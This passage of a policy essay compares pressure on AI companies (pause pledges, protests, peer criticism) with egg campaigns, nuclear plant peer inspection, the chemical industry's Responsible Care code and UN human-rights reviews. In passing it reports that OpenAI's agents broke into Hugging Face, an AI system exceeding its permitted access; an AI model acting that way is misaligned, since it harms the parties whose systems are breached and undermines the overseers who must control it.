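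Anthropic came closest to granting the request. In June its research institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier did so too and developers could verify one another's conduct. Trazzi replied that expecting to do something is different from committing to it. In November Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted it to go more slowly. None of the chief executives appears to have made the formal promise.

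The marches may have made the idea of a conditional promise better known, but they probably had little to do with the companies' growing interest in a slowdown. By the organisers' account, Amodei had said at Davos, before the march in March, that he would agree to a pause with Hassabis if coordination were possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his call in September: AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also credits the companies' alarming disclosures that year.

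The campaigners also changed their demand. After Amodei and Altman called for government action in September, Trazzi organised a march asking San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters on 17 September. In October another organisation, Irreplaceable, called a walkout in 50 cities to demand a freeze and new federal laws. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) also reported about two dozen protesters in San Francisco. Animal-welfare groups, by contrast, spent years making the same request of one company after another, so each new target could see that others had already agreed.

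### How far does the comparison hold?

The Midas Project and Stop the AI Race each asked for something specific, which the MisAnthropic Statement did not. Anyone can check whether Cognition has published a testing policy, or whether a chief executive has promised a conditional pause. Checking whether the condition has been met is harder, because the companies would have to agree on which developers count as major and what counts as credible. Anthropic also pointed out that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz (2026), and that a company which secretly continued could take the lead. A company could therefore make the promise and never have to act on it.

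Many AI companies earn most of their money from businesses, but public campaigns can still put pressure on them if those businesses care about safety or fear what their own customers will think. One reader of The Midas Project's announcement thought that the egg campaigns had only influenced companies that sold to the public. Johnston replied that animal-welfare groups had done best with catering firms, whose customers are institutions such as hospitals and universities. Losing one of those contracts can cost a caterer millions of dollars. Campaigners had also secured 586 promises from food manufacturers, some of which sell only to other businesses. The reader accepted the correction. Harris suggested that Microsoft might be more vulnerable than OpenAI, because people who objected to its chatbot could boycott its other products too.

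Johnston feared that the cost of some requests might have no upper limit, and a pause is that kind of request. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. But a conditional promise to pause costs almost nothing on the day a company makes it, so Johnston's rule suggests that companies should give in easily. Their reluctance suggests that they take the later cost seriously, or that they fear competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Scott Alexander wants companies to make the promise, but in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* on Astral Codex Ten, he acknowledged the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

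A restaurant that gives up caged eggs can buy from another farm, and nearly half of American hens are now cage-free. An AI developer can't simply buy a safer frontier model from someone else, because making the model is its business. Its customers can switch, which gives campaigners some power. People moved from ChatGPT to Claude within days during the Pentagon dispute. But customers can just as easily leave a company that pauses development for one that doesn't, including Chinese developers that campaigners in San Francisco can hardly influence. Because there are few frontier developers, campaigners have fewer companies to persuade, but Animal Charity Evaluators found that campaigns are probably weaker where a few producers control the supply and can resist together.

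When a supermarket switches to cage-free eggs, the hens that supply it are better off even if other supermarkets don't switch, but an AI company that pauses alone prevents only the disasters its own models would have caused. Alexander estimated that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent. It might even speed progress up, if the company's researchers and computing power went to the leader. OpenAI wrote in June that the pace of AI should not be left "to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a position that would also suit a company that didn't want to pause.

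Like a switch to cage-free eggs, stronger filters against biological weapons do some good even if only one company adopts them. They make that company's models less useful to an attacker, although the attacker can still look for a less careful developer. A published testing policy also has some value whatever competitors do. Campaigners who copy the egg campaigns are therefore most likely to succeed with requests like these. A pause needs nearly every leading developer to take part, so persuading them one at a time achieves little until almost all have agreed.

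## Criticism among rivals in nuclear power, chemicals and diplomacy

Many critics of AI companies work for a competitor, unlike campaigners for cage-free eggs, who don't sell eggs. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and governments also put pressure on their peers. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants in private, apparently with some success, but a regulator can step in if an operator ignores the findings. The chemical industry's shared code had no real penalties at first, and it seems to have improved the industry's reputation more than its emissions. Governments criticise their partners less harshly than they criticise others, but they are also more willing to accept criticism from them.

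### How nuclear operators watch one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King cite a study that found that shares in electrical utilities fell as a group, and they wrote in 2008 that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant since the accident. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Its first chairman said they had realised that an accident at any plant would affect all of them: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

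About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes people from other companies' plants to watch each plant's staff work. INPO then grades the plant and gives the result to its owner but not the public. When chief executives meet, they hear how the plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses the plant endangers. A poor grade can also raise the company's insurance premiums.

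If embarrassment fails, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown its own assessment to the NRC. The NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, concluded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had done much to make plants safer. No American nuclear plant has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, which fits this view, but the government also tightened its own rules after that accident. Rees gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission some of the credit too, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

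Others doubted that the NRC was a very tough regulator. The watchdog POGO, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), quoted an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO chose its quotations to embarrass the NRC, but this complaint came from inside the agency. If the complaint was fair, either INPO achieved more by itself than Rees thought, or the plants were less safe than they seemed.

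Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor lid. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years by then. The nuclear engineer Dave Lochbaum (2017) wrote that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

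As in nuclear power, a disaster caused by one AI company would probably bring strict rules or public anger on all of them. But AI companies would find INPO's method harder to copy. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company lost little by showing its mistakes to an engineer from another one. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and a visiting engineer could learn how a rival trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Independent evaluators, such as those Anthropic has let in, are a more realistic choice for examining a company's internal work.

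An AI version of INPO would also have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to. SB 53 lets California fine a developer but not block a model. A company about to overtake its competitors might decide that getting ahead was worth a bad grade and an awkward meeting.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

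The American manufacturers' trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in 1989. The code contained more than 100 practices, and a company had to adopt it to belong to the association. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress every year. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

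American law requires manufacturers to report how much of each toxic chemical their plants release, and King and Lenox used these reports to test whether the code worked. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They classed a plant as dirty if it released more than expected for its size and branch of the industry.

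Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Members also reduced their emissions, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's permanent characteristics, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the code had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did.

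King and Lenox suggest that the code could act as a "smoke screen". A careless company could join, do little and look the same from outside as a careful one. AI companies can do this too. xAI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments more than a year before it published its first system card.

The industry as a whole still cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox thought the code might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later gave most of the credit to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

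### A better reputation without lower emissions

Barnett and King found a possible reason for companies to support a code that achieved so little. They examined whether an accident at one chemical company hurt the others, as it would if they shared a reputation. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and chose 92 accidents that had killed or injured somebody, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

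For each accident, the study compared how other chemical companies' shares moved over five days with how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. For example, if a company's shares would normally have risen by 1 per cent but fell by 0.1 per cent, the loss was 1.1 per cent. The study covered 735 companies in all.

| Period | Typical loss to other companies in the same branch of the industry |
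|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980 to 1984) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985 to 1989) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990 to 2000) | negligible |

Barnett and King tested whether the losses had shrunk just because people were forgetting Bhopal, and found no sign of it. They traced the reduction to accidents at members' plants, which did less harm to other companies once the code existed, whether or not those companies had joined it.

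Barnett and King's explanation is that members had become better at talking to the public. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and members helped each other respond to emergencies. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said that its openness had eased his fears. Barnett and King did not measure this communication directly, and accidents explained only a tiny part of the movement in share prices. But their results and those of King and Lenox together suggest that an industry can reassure the public without polluting less. AI companies could similarly use well-written safety reports and friendly office visits to reassure people without making their systems safer.

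The code seems to have reduced accidents, though estimates of the effect vary. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Because companies chose whether to join, a simple comparison of members and non-members could have been misleading. One method used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected whether companies joined but should not have affected accidents directly. It suggested that the code prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Another method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

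The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates are in the code's favour. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions because accidents get more press coverage. AI companies have a similar incentive to fix current embarrassments, such as a chatbot that praises Hitler, before dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

### What outside certification changed

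Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the chemical industry at first resisted the 2000 study but then responded constructively by changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside auditors and creating a system for disciplining members. According to a federal report King cites, the study played a direct role in these changes.

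The association had other reasons to change the programme. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of what the code had originally required, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Members therefore gained less from belonging, and some had begun to distance themselves from the programme. The academics' criticism probably influenced the reform, but the association might have reformed the code anyway.

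Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. In the final version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

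The auditors' task may explain these disappointing results. They checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the standard set no limit on how much the company could release. Illinois now requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. If auditors there only confirm that a company has a risk committee and follows its own procedures, they could approve a developer whose safeguards don't work. They would learn more by trying to break the safeguards.

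### When governments criticise each other

Every few years, each member of the United Nations undergoes a Universal Periodic Review of its human rights record. Other governments make recommendations, and the government under review must say publicly which it accepts. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 of these recommendations and sorted them by how demanding they were.

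| What the recommendation did | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Praised the government or asked for very little, such as sharing good practices | 96% |
| Asked for something general, such as engaging with an issue | 84% |
| Asked the government to change its behaviour | 56% |

Terman and Voeten measured how close two governments were by how similarly they voted at the UN. They also recorded military alliances, arms sales and aid. Governments made milder recommendations to those they were close to, although the average difference was small. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their government, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke congratulated it. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subject of torture.

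Governments were also more likely to accept a recommendation from a friend. Terman and Voeten found that, among similarly demanding recommendations on the same subject, the target was 6 percentage points more likely to accept if the critic was closer to it by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries). For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. Governments were also more willing to accept advice from countries that sold them arms, but the results for allies and aid donors were less consistent. How much the critic asked for mattered more than the relationship, as governments were 28 points less likely to accept the most demanding recommendations than the mildest.

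Terman and Voeten think criticism from friends is persuasive because a government that criticises a partner risks a useful relationship, so the partner concludes that the critic must care about the issue. An enemy would have criticised the country anyway, and giving in to one can look like weakness.

The non-profit UPR Info found that within about two and a half years, governments had at least partly implemented 48 per cent of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19 per cent of the others. This difference may arise because governments mainly accept recommendations they already intended to follow.

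### Does criticism from an adversary backfire?

These results show that adversaries are less persuasive, but not that their criticism backfires. Criticism backfires when a government behaves worse than it would have without the criticism, whereas a rejected recommendation may have no effect.

Adversaries seem to choose issues on which their targets are unlikely to concede. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman reports that they are more likely to shame each other over sensitive issues. Terman also argues that governments gain socially from stigmatising an offender. If so, a critic can benefit even when the target changes nothing, and has little reason to make demands the target might accept. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements were similar, since Anthropic could gain customers whether or not OpenAI kept advertising out of ChatGPT.

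The clearest case of an AI dispute backfiring came during Musk's lawsuit, when OpenAI subpoenaed independent non-profits. OpenAI still made concessions, but the quarrel between two competitors harmed the non-profits.

An AI company's partners might have more success, whether they are investors, large customers or the companies that sell it computing power or distribute its models. When Microsoft warned its customers about Grok 4, xAI had a commercial reason to listen that it did not have with Marks or Barak. But a partner has a reason to keep quiet too. Musk stopped calling Anthropic evil when it became a customer of xAI's data centre. The comparison with diplomacy is loose, because nearly all the leading AI developers compete directly with each other and most governments do not.

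### Private pressure or public accusation?

Private criticism has advantages. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if a competitor can't use it in an advertisement. A company can also change course without seeming to give in, which may matter most when the critic is a rival. In AI, publishing the details of a broken safeguard could also help someone misuse the model before its developer fixes it.

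Because of this secrecy, people who live near a nuclear plant can't look up its INPO grade and have to trust that INPO is strict and that the owner is listening. Companies that share a reputation also have mixed motives, since they can protect it either by making a careless member safer or by helping to keep its carelessness quiet. Outsiders may not be able to tell for years which of these is happening.

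Researchers could show that Responsible Care was not working as advertised only because the law made companies publish each plant's emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. It would be very difficult in AI today, because system cards describe different tests in different ways and no regulator publishes a comparable record of every developer's incidents and safeguards. If AI companies set up a private system of mutual inspection now, outsiders would struggle to find out whether it made anyone safer.

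Public accusation therefore suits some complaints better than others. A missing system card or an abandoned promise is already visible, so raising it only in private protects only the company. Marks and Barak were therefore right to complain about Grok 4 in public. But if outsiders could exploit a flaw, the critic should normally tell the developer first.

But a company can ignore private criticism if doing so has no consequences. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can see how each company behaves and have no stake in protecting it. INPO was an insider, but it could report its findings to an informed outsider. Inspectors of AI companies could get some of the same leverage by agreeing in advance that, if a developer does not fix a serious problem by a set date, they will report it to a regulator or publish as much as they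 safely can.
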